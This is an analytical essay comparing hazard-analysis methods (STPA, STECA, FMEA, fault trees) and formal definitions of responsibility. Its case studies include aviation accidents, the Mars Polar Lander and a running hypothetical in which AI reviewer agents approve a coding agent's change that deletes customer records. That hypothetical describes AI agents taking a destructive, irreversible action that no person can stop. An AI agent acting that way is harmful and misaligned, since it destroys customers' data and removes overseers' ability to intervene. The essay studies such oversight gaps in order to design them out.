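In the fourth step, the analyst explains how each unsafe control action could happen, and how a hazard could arise when the controller gives the right command but the process does not carry it out properly. In both cases, the analyst looks for causes around the control loop. The examples below come from the handbook's running case, an aircraft's automatic brakes.

| Part of the loop | Standard causes of failure | Example |
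|---|---|---|
| Controller | It breaks down or loses power | The brake computer fails during landing |
| Control algorithm | The rule is wrong, badly implemented or out of date | Processing delays make the computer brake too late |
| Process model | It does not match reality, even where the feedback is correct | Wheel speed touches zero for a moment during anti-skid braking, and the computer registers that the aircraft has stopped |
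| Sensors and feedback | Feedback is missing, late, wrong or misleading | The wheels slide on a wet runway and turn too slowly to signal touchdown |
| Actuators and control path | The command gets lost, arrives late or has the wrong effect | A wiring error stops the brake command from reaching the actuator |
| Controlled process | It does not respond, or another command overrides this one | An earlier command has switched the brakes to a mode that bypasses the computer |

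Another cause is an unsafe command from a different controller, which the analyst will already have found by examining that controller's commands. To cover security, the analyst asks at each point how an attacker could produce the same effect, for instance by faking the wheel-speed signal.

Leveson and Thomas warn against stopping at a list of causes like the one in the table. Considering each cause alone hides how the causes combine and turns STPA back into the older methods that examine one component failure at a time. A scenario should give the full explanation, including why any feedback is missing or misleading, because nobody can fix the feedback without knowing that.

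**Scenario 1, for UCA-2.** The coding agent proposes to remove a database table that it describes as unused. The reviewers try the change on a test copy of the database, where the table is empty because the company keeps real customer data out of its test systems. The test therefore shows no deleted records, and two reviewers register the change as harmless and approve it. It goes live within five minutes and deletes every customer record in the table.

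**In scenario 2, a safe command has no effect.** The first reviewer recognises the danger and rejects the change at once. The other two approve it for the reasons in scenario 1. The release service receives all three votes correctly, but its rule lets two approvals override one rejection, so the change goes live.

In scenario 1 the feedback is accurate but misleading. Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem with a wheel-speed sensor that reads zero because the wheels have locked while the aircraft is still moving. Scenario 2 is the voting pattern RAA, which is a void only when the reviewers vote together, but the scenario is worded the same whether or not they do.

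### The list of constraints

The analyst now inverts the unsafe control actions into rules for the controllers and adds requirements that would block the scenarios.

| Constraint | Follows from |
|---|---|
| C-1: A reviewer must approve, and must not reject, a change that removes a destructive change from the live product | UCA-1, UCA-5 |
| C-2: A reviewer must not approve a destructive change | UCA-2 |
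| C-3: A reviewer must not approve a change that the coding agent can still revise | UCA-3 |
| C-4: A reviewer must reject a destructive change before the other two have approved it | UCA-4, UCA-6 |
| C-5: The test copy must hold realistic records in every table that holds customer records in the live product | Scenario 1 |
| C-6: The release service must wait for all three votes and hold back any change that a reviewer has rejected as destructive | UCA-6, scenario 2 |

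Every row traces back through H-1 to L-1. If the company later changes its voting rule, its engineers can see which constraints depended on the old one. They can also write a test for each constraint, or rank the constraints by how serious the loss each one traces to is.

The list does not establish whether the system is safe. The control structure is a diagram that cannot be run, and the constraints specify what must be true of the design without showing that it is. If every reviewer always obeyed C-2, the hazard could not arise through a vote, but STPA has no step for asking what happens when one reviewer obeys and the others do not. The omission is visible in C-4, which no reviewer can be sure of obeying because whether a rejection comes in time depends on how fast the other two vote.

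C-6 would repair this because it is in effect a veto limited to one kind of danger. A reviewer that mistakes an urgent fix for a destructive change could still block the fix, though less often than under a general veto. A void check would not have led to C-5, because a game model of the votes does not include the test database. If the test table is empty, all three reviewers may have a veto and still not use it.

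Baumgart, of Volvo Autonomous Solutions, and Punnekkat make a related complaint in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, which applies STPA to a quarry where driverless vehicles carry crushed rock. A central server directs the vehicles, and a human operator can ask it to hand one over for remote control. Even a simplified version of this exchange gave them fifteen unsafe control actions in a first brainstorming session. In one, the server releases a vehicle that nobody has asked for, which may then move with no controller connected. Baumgart and Punnekkat argue that because the analyst examines one control action at a time, STPA cannot find dangers that come from combinations of commands, cascading failures or machines that disagree about the state of the whole site. They propose adding formal models to look for such cases.

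"Cannot" is too strong for the method as Leveson and Thomas describe it. They allow the context of an unsafe control action to include earlier commands and the states of other controllers, and they list conflicting commands among the causes of failure, which is how scenario 2 was found. But an analyst has to think of each combination, because no step in the method generates them all. Three reviewers with two possible votes each have only eight combinations, but a fleet has far more.

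### Comparisons with other methods

STPA is usually compared with three older methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects upwards through the system. Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, breaking an accident down into combinations of causes joined by "and" and "or". In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks how each part of a design could deviate from what its designers intended.

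Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios these methods found and many more, often involving software or accidents without any failure, and took much less time and money. They add that in some trials the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only those using STPA found its cause. These are the developers' own claims. The handbook deliberately leaves out references and points readers to workshop presentations, so it gives no figures for HAZOP or the other methods that a reader could check.

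*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes a more open test at the University of Stuttgart. The 21 participants, mostly master's students, had experience with embedded software but little with safety analysis. The experimenters randomly divided them into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and the system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. For each task, the students had two hours of training in the method, then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

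| Average over three groups | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of all types of requirement | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The differences in the share of requirements and the extra time that STPA took were both statistically significant. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner concluded that STPA was the most thorough method and the slowest.

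The experimenters' first measure, which they call recall, is the number of requirements from one method divided by the number from all three. The three averages add up to exactly one, as they would if the total were the sum of the groups' counts. A high score therefore means that a group wrote down more requirements than the others. It does not show how many of the real requirements the group found, because the experimenters had no independent list to compare with. The time figures are also doubtful, because the STPA groups used an average of 116 of the 120 minutes allowed and may have run out of time. Their output per minute was about 10% higher than that of the FMEA groups and nearly 50% higher than that of the groups using fault trees.

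Although the experiment had 21 participants, each group handed in one joint report per task, so every average is based on only three reports. The experimenters did not invent STPA, but their research group included a developer of STPA software tools, who took part in the pilot study.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, reached a different result for a car collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and then brakes if the driver does not react. Sulaman, a researcher at Lund University, analysed the system with STPA. Beer, a consultant with twenty years in industry, then applied FMEA to the same documents without seeing Sulaman's results. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, for a total of 30 different hazards. The analysts did not time themselves exactly, but estimated afterwards that the two methods had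 taken about equally long.

Sulaman and colleagues state that STPA and FMEA shared 13 hazards and that STPA alone found 9, but their item-by-item comparison has 11 STPA hazards with no counterpart in the FMEA list. The other 11 STPA hazards match 13 FMEA hazards, because two of them are broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. FMEA alone found 8.

The hazards that only STPA found included unneeded automatic braking triggered by a false signal, an example of the second type of unsafe control action, a command given in the wrong context. Only FMEA identified the hazards of a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and of an attacker imitating a measuring device. Both methods found many software hazards, which counts against the claim by STPA's supporters that the older methods can't find them, although Beer used a version of FMEA that its developers had extended to software.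 STPA gave a fuller account of causes, especially communication errors. FMEA scored each hazard's risk by its severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and STPA has no such step. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods complemented each other and that neither was enough alone.

They also point out that most earlier comparisons came from people who had helped develop STPA. One compared STPA with the fault trees used to certify Japan's H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned craft that carries supplies to the International Space Station. The analysts reported that STPA found all the causes in the fault trees and others in the software and the system's design. In another comparison, STPA yielded 19 safety requirements missing from the official analyses of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean. Such extra findings are useful to the engineers but weaker as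 evidence about methods, because a fresh team using the older method might also have found something to add.

### Analysts, completeness and time

The collision avoidance study had one analyst for each method, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the lists came from the methods and how much from the analysts, Sulaman and Beer. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts who start with the same information will very probably get different results, whatever the method. The Stuttgart experiment has the same limitation, because its three STPA groups each examined a different system. Their scores were close, with a standard deviation of 0.038 around an average of 0.443, but similar scores wouldn't show that the groups had found similar things. Measuring agreement would require several teams to apply the same method to the same system, which neither study did.

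STPA's developers say the procedure catches many individual mistakes. If an analyst wrongly draws a command as feedback, the third step will miss it, but in the fourth step the analyst asks what happens if that feedback is late or missing, and arrives at the same scenario. If an unsafe control action leads to none of the listed hazards, a hazard is probably missing from the first step. These checks work only if the analyst has put the item somewhere in the diagram. If nobody had included the test database in the reviewers' case, either as feedback or as the source of it, the constraint on its contents would be missing too, and the rest of the table would not reveal the omission.

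This is also why the proof that the four types are complete gives only limited assurance. It shows that every unsafe command falls under one of the four types, but not how many contexts the analyst should consider under each. No such proof covers the standard causes in the control loop, and Thomas reproduces Leveson's diagram of them with a note that it is a starting point and not meant to be complete. Sulaman and colleagues take from the air traffic study the practical rule that an analyst can stop refining a cause once they see an effective way to prevent it. For scenario 1, that point came with the requirement for realistic test data. There is no similar rule for when an analyst has enough scenarios. The void check has a definite end, but it is complete only for the states and moves in the model.

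Evidence on how long STPA takes is mixed. It took about a quarter longer than FMEA in Stuttgart, about as long in the collision avoidance study, and much less time according to its developers. The size of the system may explain some of the difference. Advocates of STPA argue that FMEA becomes slow on a large system because the analyst begins with every possible failure of every component, while an STPA analyst pursues only what leads to a hazard. A two-hour exercise on a train door would be unlikely to show that advantage. Training also takes time. The Stuttgart students had two hours of it, while Thomas puts it at about forty hours of practical instruction, after which participants must meet 25 criteria on a real system to earn a certificate.

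## Hazards that no one controls

Constraint C-4 requires a destructive change to be rejected in time, but under majority rule no single reviewer can guarantee this. A company can also make the opposite mistake and leave the power to prevent a harm with a party that has no duty to use it. An assignment gap is a hazard that no one has the duty to control. An ability gap is a hazard that no single party has the power to prevent, whoever holds the duty. A party has this power only if it can prevent the hazard whatever the others do, so the void check looks for ability gaps.

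The three-reviewer case supplies an example of each combination of duty and power. The hazard is a destructive change going live.

| | Can keep the change out alone | Cannot keep it out alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the duty to** | Each reviewer under the veto rule | Each reviewer under majority rule |
| **Has no such duty** | The coding agent, which could refrain from proposing the change | The release manager, whose duty starts after release |

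A hazard has an assignment gap if the top row is empty and an ability gap if the left column is empty. Under majority rule, the coding agent is the only party in the left column, but the void check leaves it out, so the column is empty. If the analyst counted the coding agent, the hazard would have neither gap, but the system would be no safer because no party would have both the duty and the power.

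An assignment gap is easy to see in a control diagram, because the analyst lists responsibilities beside each controller and links them to hazards. A hazard linked to no controller has no one assigned to control it. The game model leaves duties out, so a void check can pass a system with an assignment gap. For example, the rule that lets one reviewer decide alone leaves no void for either kind of mistake. But if the company has told that reviewer only to block dangerous changes, nobody has the duty to get an urgent fix released.

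The ability gap is easy to miss in a diagram. Under majority rule, the diagram lists "keep destructive changes out of the live product" beside all three reviewers' names, so the hazard looks covered three times.

### Looking for missing duties in a plan

Engineers can look for assignment gaps before anyone has designed the system. Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, introduced Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) for this stage because STPA works better on a more mature design. STECA starts from a concept of operations, a document in ordinary language that describes how a planned system will work and leaves many assumptions unstated. They cite a 1984 estimate that, at this stage, engineers on defence projects make 70 to 80% of the decisions that affect safety.

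The analyst goes through the document and asks what each passage is about, whether that thing acts as a controller, an actuator, a sensor or a controlled process, and what it does in that role. This produces a set of control loops, which the analyst joins into one control structure. The analyst then asks three questions:

1. Is some controller responsible for preventing each hazard, and does any other goal in the system conflict with that responsibility?
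2. Is each control loop complete? The controller needs a proper goal, a way to act on the process and feedback about changes in it.
3. Where several controllers affect the same process, are their commands and their process models consistent, and is it clear whose command has priority?

For the first question, Fleming and Leveson require each hazard to have at least one controller responsible for preventing it. They applied this rule to Trajectory-Based Operations, a US Federal Aviation Administration plan for aircraft to follow computed paths that specify where each one should be at every moment. One hazard is that two aircraft come closer together than the required separation, which is five nautical miles en route. The plan satisfies the rule for this hazard because air traffic controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

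But the plan also gives those controllers the duty to keep each aircraft on its agreed path. To test for a conflict, Fleming and Leveson ask whether any single action could both fulfil this duty and cause the hazard. Ordering a pilot back to the agreed path does both if another aircraft is in the way. They therefore require separation to take precedence in every procedure, algorithm and display. For instance, if a separation alert and a path alert occur together, the separation alert must be more prominent.

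An official hazard analysis of the same plan had attributed a controller's mistake to "human error" and listed safeguards such as requiring the pilot to accept the change. STECA gives designers much more useful information in this example. However, the comparison comes from the method's inventors and includes only sample results, so we can't tell from it how many hazards either analysis missed.

The conflict test also applies to the reviewers. Suppose the company tells them both to release urgent security fixes quickly and to keep destructive changes out. Approving a fix that also deletes a table of customer records would fulfil the first duty but cause the hazard, so the company has to specify which duty takes priority.

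STECA is less useful for finding ability gaps. The second question comes closest to finding them, but a reviewer with one vote in three passes it, because the vote affects what goes live. An analyst asking the third question would notice that three reviewers affect the same release, as Fleming and Leveson used it to find that two parties could command the same aircraft. The analyst would not necessarily work out that none of the three reviewers can stop a release alone.

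### Six weaknesses in how people share out duties

A duty may go undone even if it appears on a diagram. In *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, Sommerville proposes drawing a separate diagram of who is responsible for what in an organisation and using it to look for weaknesses. He lists six of these "responsibility vulnerabilities", which are states of a system in which someone may fail to carry out a responsibility and so cause a wider failure.

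| Vulnerability | What is wrong | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | No one has the responsibility for a critical task | Check that every responsibility has a holder, especially for when things go wrong |
| Duplicated | Several parties believe they hold the same responsibility, and may interpret it differently | Model the responsibilities in detail and look for overlaps |
| Uncommunicated | The formal holder does not know about it | Go through the diagram with the people named in it |
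| Misassigned | The holder lacks the competence or resources | Ask the holders, and compare them with what the task requires |
| Overload | The holder can't carry out all their responsibilities, often because an emergency adds to the routine work | Combine the diagrams and see how much falls to each party |
| Fragility | No backup can take over if the holder is unavailable | Check that each critical responsibility has more than one holder |

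Sommerville explains that unassigned responsibilities are most common where designers consider only what normally happens. The company's rules for the reviewers have this weakness because they cover approvals and rejections but not a reviewer that crashes. If the other two then disagree, the change waits, because it has only one approval and nobody has the duty to decide. Waiting is safe if the change is destructive but dangerous if it is an urgent fix. A diagram of normal operation would not reveal this assignment gap.

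An uncommunicated responsibility is harder to find because the diagram is correct. Suppose the company's policy makes each reviewer responsible for keeping destructive changes out, but the reviewer programs receive instructions only to check that the code runs and is easy to read. The reviewers would have the duty on paper, and the veto rule would let them block a change, but they could still approve a deletion in well-written code. Sommerville recommends meetings where human staff see what they are responsible for. For programs, an analyst can compare the policy with the instructions.

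A responsibility is misassigned when its holder lacks the competence or resources for it. Sommerville separately describes responsibility without authority, as when a manager must cut a department's costs but someone else decides on its staffing. A reviewer under majority rule is in much the same position. The organisation can fix the manager's problem by giving the manager control of staffing or giving the duty to whoever has that control. But under majority rule, moving the duty to another reviewer does not help because no reviewer has the power, so the company has to change the procedure.

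The usual remedy for fragility, which Sommerville recommends, is to give a critical responsibility to more than one party. This needs a similar qualification. A backup who takes over when the first holder is absent has the same power as the first holder. If the company instead adds reviewers who decide by majority vote, more parties hold the responsibility, but none can carry it out alone.

Sommerville also separates two kinds of responsibility that often belong to different parties. Consequential responsibility determines who gets the blame or credit for an outcome. Causal responsibility is the job of making something happen or preventing it. A security officer might have consequential responsibility for a building, while a janitor has the causal responsibility of checking at night that the doors are locked. The officer keeps the consequential responsibility even after delegating part of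 the work. Baier and colleagues use "causal responsibility" for a but-for test, whereas Sommerville uses it for a task, which someone holds even if nothing goes wrong.

His main example is a British hospital. The bed manager had consequential responsibility for finding beds for new patients. An admissions secretary allocated the beds using a database, which ward nurses were supposed to update whenever a patient left. The nurses often did this late because other patients needed care. Sometimes they delayed it deliberately to keep a bed for a patient whose planned operation the hospital might otherwise cancel. The directorate manager had authority over bed allocation but could not order the nurses to stop, because they reported to a different manager. When the database showed no free beds, the bed manager telephoned the wards or walked round them to look for one, and she did not regard the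 inaccurate database as a problem.

The researchers learned this by observing the hospital and talking to its staff. Sommerville admits that people find it hard to describe their responsibilities when asked, and that few organisations have the time or money for such a study. He also warns that a diagram may be inaccurate or out of date. His case shows that a diagram can present such findings clearly, but not whether drawing one would have uncovered them.

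### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, noted that the military's accident report had focused on command and control problems. Leveson's detailed analysis of the accident shows how a duty can go unperformed when each person has good reason to think that someone else is performing it.

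The aircraft belonged to an international force that enforced a no-fly zone to protect Kurdish refugees. An AWACS aircraft, a converted airliner with a large radar, directed air traffic. Each day, fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered. The force had made an official exception for the Army's helicopters, but nobody had told the fighter pilots, so they expected no friendly aircraft when they found two helicopters. The lead pilot passed them at more than 500 miles an hour, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and attacked. The weather was clear, and all the equipment worked as intended, except perhaps the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft.

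The table compares who was responsible for the helicopters on paper with what people believed or did.

| Stage | Responsibility on paper | What people believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the flight | The Air Force command directed all aircraft in the zone and published the daily schedule | The Army sent its plans to a joint operations centre, which had no procedure for passing them to the Air Force schedulers |
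| Entering the zone | The en-route controller on the AWACS had to hand the helicopters over to the zone controller | By custom, the en-route controller kept them, because they usually went only just over the border |
| Flying deep into the zone | The zone controller directed friendly aircraft, and the surveillance section tracked unidentified ones | The en-route controller thought they were still near the border. The surveillance officer thought her section covered only the area south of the zone, while the other controllers thought it covered unidentified aircraft everywhere |
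| The attack | An Air Force commander on the AWACS had to approve it, except in an emergency | The commander expected the pilots to ask him first, and the lead pilot fired without asking |

The head of the AWACS mission crew testified that nobody was specifically responsible for monitoring helicopter traffic in the zone, and that his crew did not think their orders covered helicopters. Another crew member testified that an instructor had told them on arrival, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them." But the helicopter pilots believed that the AWACS was tracking them, and so did the general in charge of the operation, who often flew on the helicopters as a passenger.

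Three of Sommerville's vulnerabilities fit the case, including unassigned and misassigned duties. The duty of coordinating the Army and Air Force became unassigned when the staff member who had done it left and nobody took over. The AWACS commander's duty to control combat was misassigned, because he could not read the symbols on his radar screen and thought that a pilot who reported being "engaged" was only going down for a closer look.

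Accounts of the accident differ on whether the AWACS crew was responsible for tracking helicopters. Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims, quotes an AWACS manual that required crews to record helicopters' positions every two minutes over Iraq. If she is right, the crew had a duty they seem not to have known about. Scott Snook, who also wrote a book on the accident, states that there were no written procedures for controlling helicopters, which would mean that no one had given the crew this duty.

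Snook attributes the missed handover to a broken radar console, which forced the en-route controller to sit away from the zone controller. Leveson finds this unconvincing, because en-route controllers usually kept control of the helicopters even when they sat next to the zone controller. Two handovers within a few minutes seemed a waste of effort. The shortcut was safe as long as the helicopters stayed near the border, but on the day of the accident they flew much further.

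Some of the evidence comes from people who faced possible court martial and had reason to claim that a duty was unclear. Leveson allows that their conflicting testimony may reflect attempts to justify themselves, real confusion or both. The military's response suggests that at least some of the confusion was real. Among other changes, the military defined responsibilities for air operations more clearly and required AWACS controllers to watch the whole zone and regularly broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters.

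The shootdown shows a limit of STECA's rule. On paper, the AWACS crew was responsible for all friendly aircraft in the zone, so an analyst who read only the orders would have found a responsible controller, even though in practice nobody was looking after the helicopters. A void check would also have found nothing wrong if its model let the second pilot fire only on the lead pilot's order, as the chain of command required, because the lead pilot could then have saved everyone by holding fire.

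### Whether to count AI agents

The controllers and pilots over Iraq were all people, but most of the parties in the three-reviewer case are programs, and the result of the void check depends on whether the analyst counts programs as able to hold responsibility. Sommerville would count them for causal responsibility, which the hospital's database held when it supplied information about free beds. But only a person, a role or an organisation can hold consequential responsibility, because "automated components cannot be blamed".

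Mohsen and Naumov make no such distinction. In one of their examples, a company owns six factories, and an AI agent called Red chooses which of three lakes each factory pollutes. Each lake borders four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump there. Red can always spread the pollution evenly, so Red is responsible whenever fish die. The company then replaces Red with three AI agents that each choose for two factories. Mohsen and Naumov prove that two of the three are now responsible for any deaths, and call this peer oversight. The company is not an agent in either version.

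Sommerville disagrees with Mohsen and Naumov less than it seems. Mohsen and Naumov base their definition of counterfactual responsibility on a principle discussed by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that a person is morally responsible for an act only if the person could have done otherwise. The principle makes this ability necessary for moral responsibility, whereas their definition makes a version of it sufficient for counterfactual responsibility. A program can therefore be responsible in their sense without being open to blame. The company has to decide whether it wants to know that a person can stop a deletion, or only that some person or program can.

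If the analyst counts every agent in the review, the veto rule still has 3-oversight because all three reviewers are responsible for its only harmful sequence, AAA.

For the second run, the analyst keeps the same diagram but counts only people and organisations, so the reviewers' votes become moves by the environment. The release manager, the only person in the case, has no move before release. If the reviewers approve a change just after the manager has read the hourly summary, it goes live within five minutes, and the manager cannot read about it for at least another 55 minutes. Working backwards, the analyst marks AAA, then AA, A and the start, since at least one move from each leads to the harm. None of these states is safe for the manager, so the route to AAA remains and is a void.

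| Who counts as an agent | Responsible for AAA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers and the manager | Three reviewers | Passes, with 3-oversight |
| People and organisations only | Nobody | Fails |

One could argue that the company, as an organisation, should count as responsible because it could have decided not to let AI agents release changes at all. But adding that decision to the model would make the company responsible for every deletion under any voting rule, just as adding the coding agent's proposal would make the coding agent responsible every time. If the model instead treated the company as the player casting all three reviewers' votes, the system would pass with 1-oversight. However, that model assumes that the company chooses each vote, when in fact it sets up the programs and learns afterwards how they voted.

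Failing the second run means that no person could have stopped this change. Someone may still be to blame for it. On Sommerville's account, a party that delegates a task keeps the consequential responsibility for it, so the company may well have to answer for the deletion.

The first run shows whether one properly working reviewer is enough to stop a destructive change. The second shows whether a person can still stop it when all the programs fail together. The programs could all fail for the same reason, such as the empty test table that made the change look harmless, and three vetoes would then give much less protection than three independent ones would.

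Changing the voting rule cannot fix the second result, because any rule that lets the reviewers' votes alone release a change leaves the manager with no action to take. One repair is to hold every approved change until the manager has read about it and agreed. The manager could then stop any destructive change, but an urgent fix might wait an hour or more. The manager's agreement also wouldn't help with a fix that the reviewers had blocked.

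Another repair is to keep deleted records recoverable for a day and let the manager restore them. If the harm is the permanent loss of records, the manager can then prevent it, and the system passes the check without slowing any release. In practice, either repair works only if the manager can tell from one line in a summary that a change deletes customer records.

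## Controllers that lack the feedback they need

A party with the duty and the power to prevent a harm can still fail to do so because it does not know that it is time to act. In STPA's terms, its process model does not match the actual process. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen, and each could affect the three-reviewer case.

| Cause of the mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller receives wrong feedback | A faulty test run reports that a change deletes nothing |
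| The feedback is correct, but the controller misreads or ignores it | The summary mentions a deleted table, and the manager takes it for a temporary one |
| The feedback arrives late or never | The manager reads about a change an hour after its release |
| The feedback does not exist | No report tells the reviewers which tables hold customer records |

Leveson and Thomas also describe a common flaw in which a controller gets no confirmation of its last command and proceeds as if it had worked. A manager who orders a destructive change withdrawn and never checks the result may leave the change live for days.

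One example is a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and ran into a highway embankment. The pilots could have left the engines alone, but they had no reason to, given what they believed about the aircraft.

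### The Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander's software alone controlled when the descent engines shut off. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reconstructs how the software probably shut them off in mid-air. The software read a magnetic sensor on each landing leg every 10 milliseconds and counted two "on" readings in a row as a touchdown. When the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, the sensors tended to give a brief false signal, often long enough to count as a touchdown, and the software stored it.

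At 40 metres, the radar reading cleared the software to act on touchdown signals. The software first checked whether any sensor was stuck on, but the false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed. The false signal was still stored as a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines. The radar reading that allowed the shutdown was also evidence that the craft was still in the air, but the software did not use it to reject the stored touchdown. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, puts the impact speed at about 22 metres per second, against a planned 2.4. Casani, who chaired the board, called the evidence for this account compelling but noted that no flight data confirm the account.

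A team that reviewed the landing in advance had included this failure in a fault tree, but JPL reports that the contractor's description of the software and its testing left the team unconcerned.

A void check on the landing would have found no void. At 40 metres, the software could either shut the engines off or keep them running, which would have led to a safe landing. The state is therefore safe for the software, and the software counts as responsible for the crash. This is correct about what the software had the power to do. But the backward pass assumes that every agent knows which state it is in, and while still in the air, the lander's software had the same record of a touchdown that it would have had on the ground.

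### One reviewer and two kinds of change

An analyst can model this kind of ignorance, as Naumov and Tao do, by linking any two states that an agent cannot tell apart. The agent has the same moves available in linked states, and a strategy counts only if it is uniform, meaning that it picks the same move in all of them. An agent can guarantee safety in a state only if a single move works in every state linked to it.

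One example is drawing straws, which decided a tied election for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England in 2017. Alice holds a short straw and a long one, and Bob picks left or right. In each arrangement, one of Bob's moves wins, so the ordinary backward pass counts him as able to win. But the two arrangements look the same to him, and no single choice wins in both.

The same requirement changes the result for the rule that one reviewer decides alone. This rule left no void for either kind of mistake when the two were checked separately, each starting from a known kind of proposal. Now suppose the reviewer cannot tell whether a proposal is a destructive change or an urgent fix, perhaps because the test database is empty and neither change appears to delete anything.

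| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Destructive change** | Customers lose records | No harm |
| **Urgent fix** | No harm | The security hole stays open |

If only the deletion counts as harm, rejecting is safe in both situations. The reviewer can therefore guarantee safety by rejecting everything, and is responsible if it approves a destructive change. The check finds no void, even though the reviewer cannot tell which changes are dangerous.

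If blocking a fix also counts as harm, approving is unsafe when the change is destructive, and rejecting is unsafe when it is a fix. Neither move is safe in both situations, so the reviewer cannot guarantee safety in either, and both harms are voids. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the choice may be wrong in either situation.

| What counts as harm | Reviewer can tell the changes apart | Reviewer cannot tell them apart |
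|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | No void | No void, because it can reject everything |
| Blocked fix only | No void | No void, because it can approve everything |
| Both | No void | Two voids |

Checking each harm separately therefore misses this void, even when the model includes the reviewer's ignorance. The analyst has to check both harms together, because the strategy that avoids one causes the other.

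Better feedback removes the void without giving anyone more power. If the test database holds realistic records, as constraint C-5 requires, the reviewer can see that the destructive change deletes them, and the two situations are no longer linked. Baier and colleagues describe a game with the same pattern, where the harm occurs if two coins show different sides. In one branch, two players each choose a side without seeing the other's choice, and neither is solely responsible for a mismatch. In the other branch, chance tosses one coin and a player sees the result before choosing a side for the other coin. That player is solely responsible for a mismatch, although the available moves are the same.

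A third option is to hold the change for a person who can tell the difference. This would also remove the void if that person reviewed the change before the delay caused harm.

### Unsafe to give and unsafe to withhold

According to Leveson and Thomas, it is unsafe for an aircraft's crew to leave the brake computer on when the braking system behaves abnormally, or to switch it off when the system is working normally and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function. The crew must therefore be able to tell normal from abnormal behaviour. Without feedback that shows the difference, they have the same problem as the reviewer who cannot tell a fix from a deletion.

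Whenever a command has both kinds of entry, the controller needs feedback that distinguishes the two contexts. The analyst can use the table to find which pairs of states the controller must tell apart, then check whether its feedback lets it do so. This is another reason for contexts to describe actual conditions. An entry such as "the crew switches off the computer because they think the brakes are faulty" would not show which conditions the crew has to distinguish.

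The lander's shutdown command also has both kinds of entry. Giving it at 40 metres destroys the craft, and withholding it on the ground may tip the craft over, because the engines have to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown. The software gave the command when it had a stored touchdown signal, a sensor that had passed its check, and clearance from the radar. After a false signal, all three conditions held at 40 metres, just as they would after a real landing, so no rule using only those conditions could be right in both situations. The engineers on the next lander project separated the two situations by adding a line of code that clears the stored signal before each new reading.

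An analyst using STPA can still miss the second harm. If a destructive change is the only listed hazard, a reviewer that approves nothing except the removal of such a change satisfies every constraint on its votes. But the STPA table has a cell for withholding each command, which at least prompts the analyst to consider whether a refusal could hurt anyone. In a void check, the analyst can define the harm as a deletion and never consider that question.

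### What a responsible agent has to know

Researchers have built knowledge into the definition of responsibility in different ways. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) hold a group responsible for a harm if, at some state leading up to it, the group had a uniform strategy that would have avoided it and no smaller part of the group did.

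They illustrate this with a king who dies after four community leaders put pills in his wine. Two leaders hold 1 and 3 grams of poison, and the other two hold 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but four grams of either left over will kill. The poison holders act first, and nobody knows what the others have done. All four add their pills, and the four grams of excess antidote kill the king. No leader alone could have guaranteed his survival, so his death is a void. The two antidote holders could have guaranteed it together without knowing what the poison holders had done. If the one with 3 grams adds his pill and the other holds back, at most 3 grams of either substance remain, whatever is already in the wine.

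Surprisingly, this definition makes the reviewer who cannot tell the two changes apart responsible for either harm. The strategy must be uniform, but it only has to succeed from the actual state. If the change was destructive, rejecting everything would have avoided the harm, so the reviewer is responsible for the deletion. If it was a fix, approving everything would have avoided the harm, so the reviewer is responsible for blocking it. Neither harm is a void, even though the reviewer had no way to know which strategy to use. Baier and colleagues' definition of strategic responsibility avoids this result by requiring the strategy to succeed from every state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Naumov and Tao's definition has the same effect. A company that wants to know whether it can rely on the reviewer needs one of these stricter definitions.

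*Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) explains the difference by separating having a strategy, knowing that one has it, and knowing what it is. In its example, the British receive an intelligence report and know that they have a strategy that would save a convoy, but not which one. The reviewer likewise knows that one of its two moves, approving or rejecting, is safe, but not which. Responsibility depends on what an agent knows when it acts. *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2023) makes this explicit by using *ex ante* knowledge, or knowledge before the event. The reviewer will learn which move was right once the records are gone, but that does not make it responsible.

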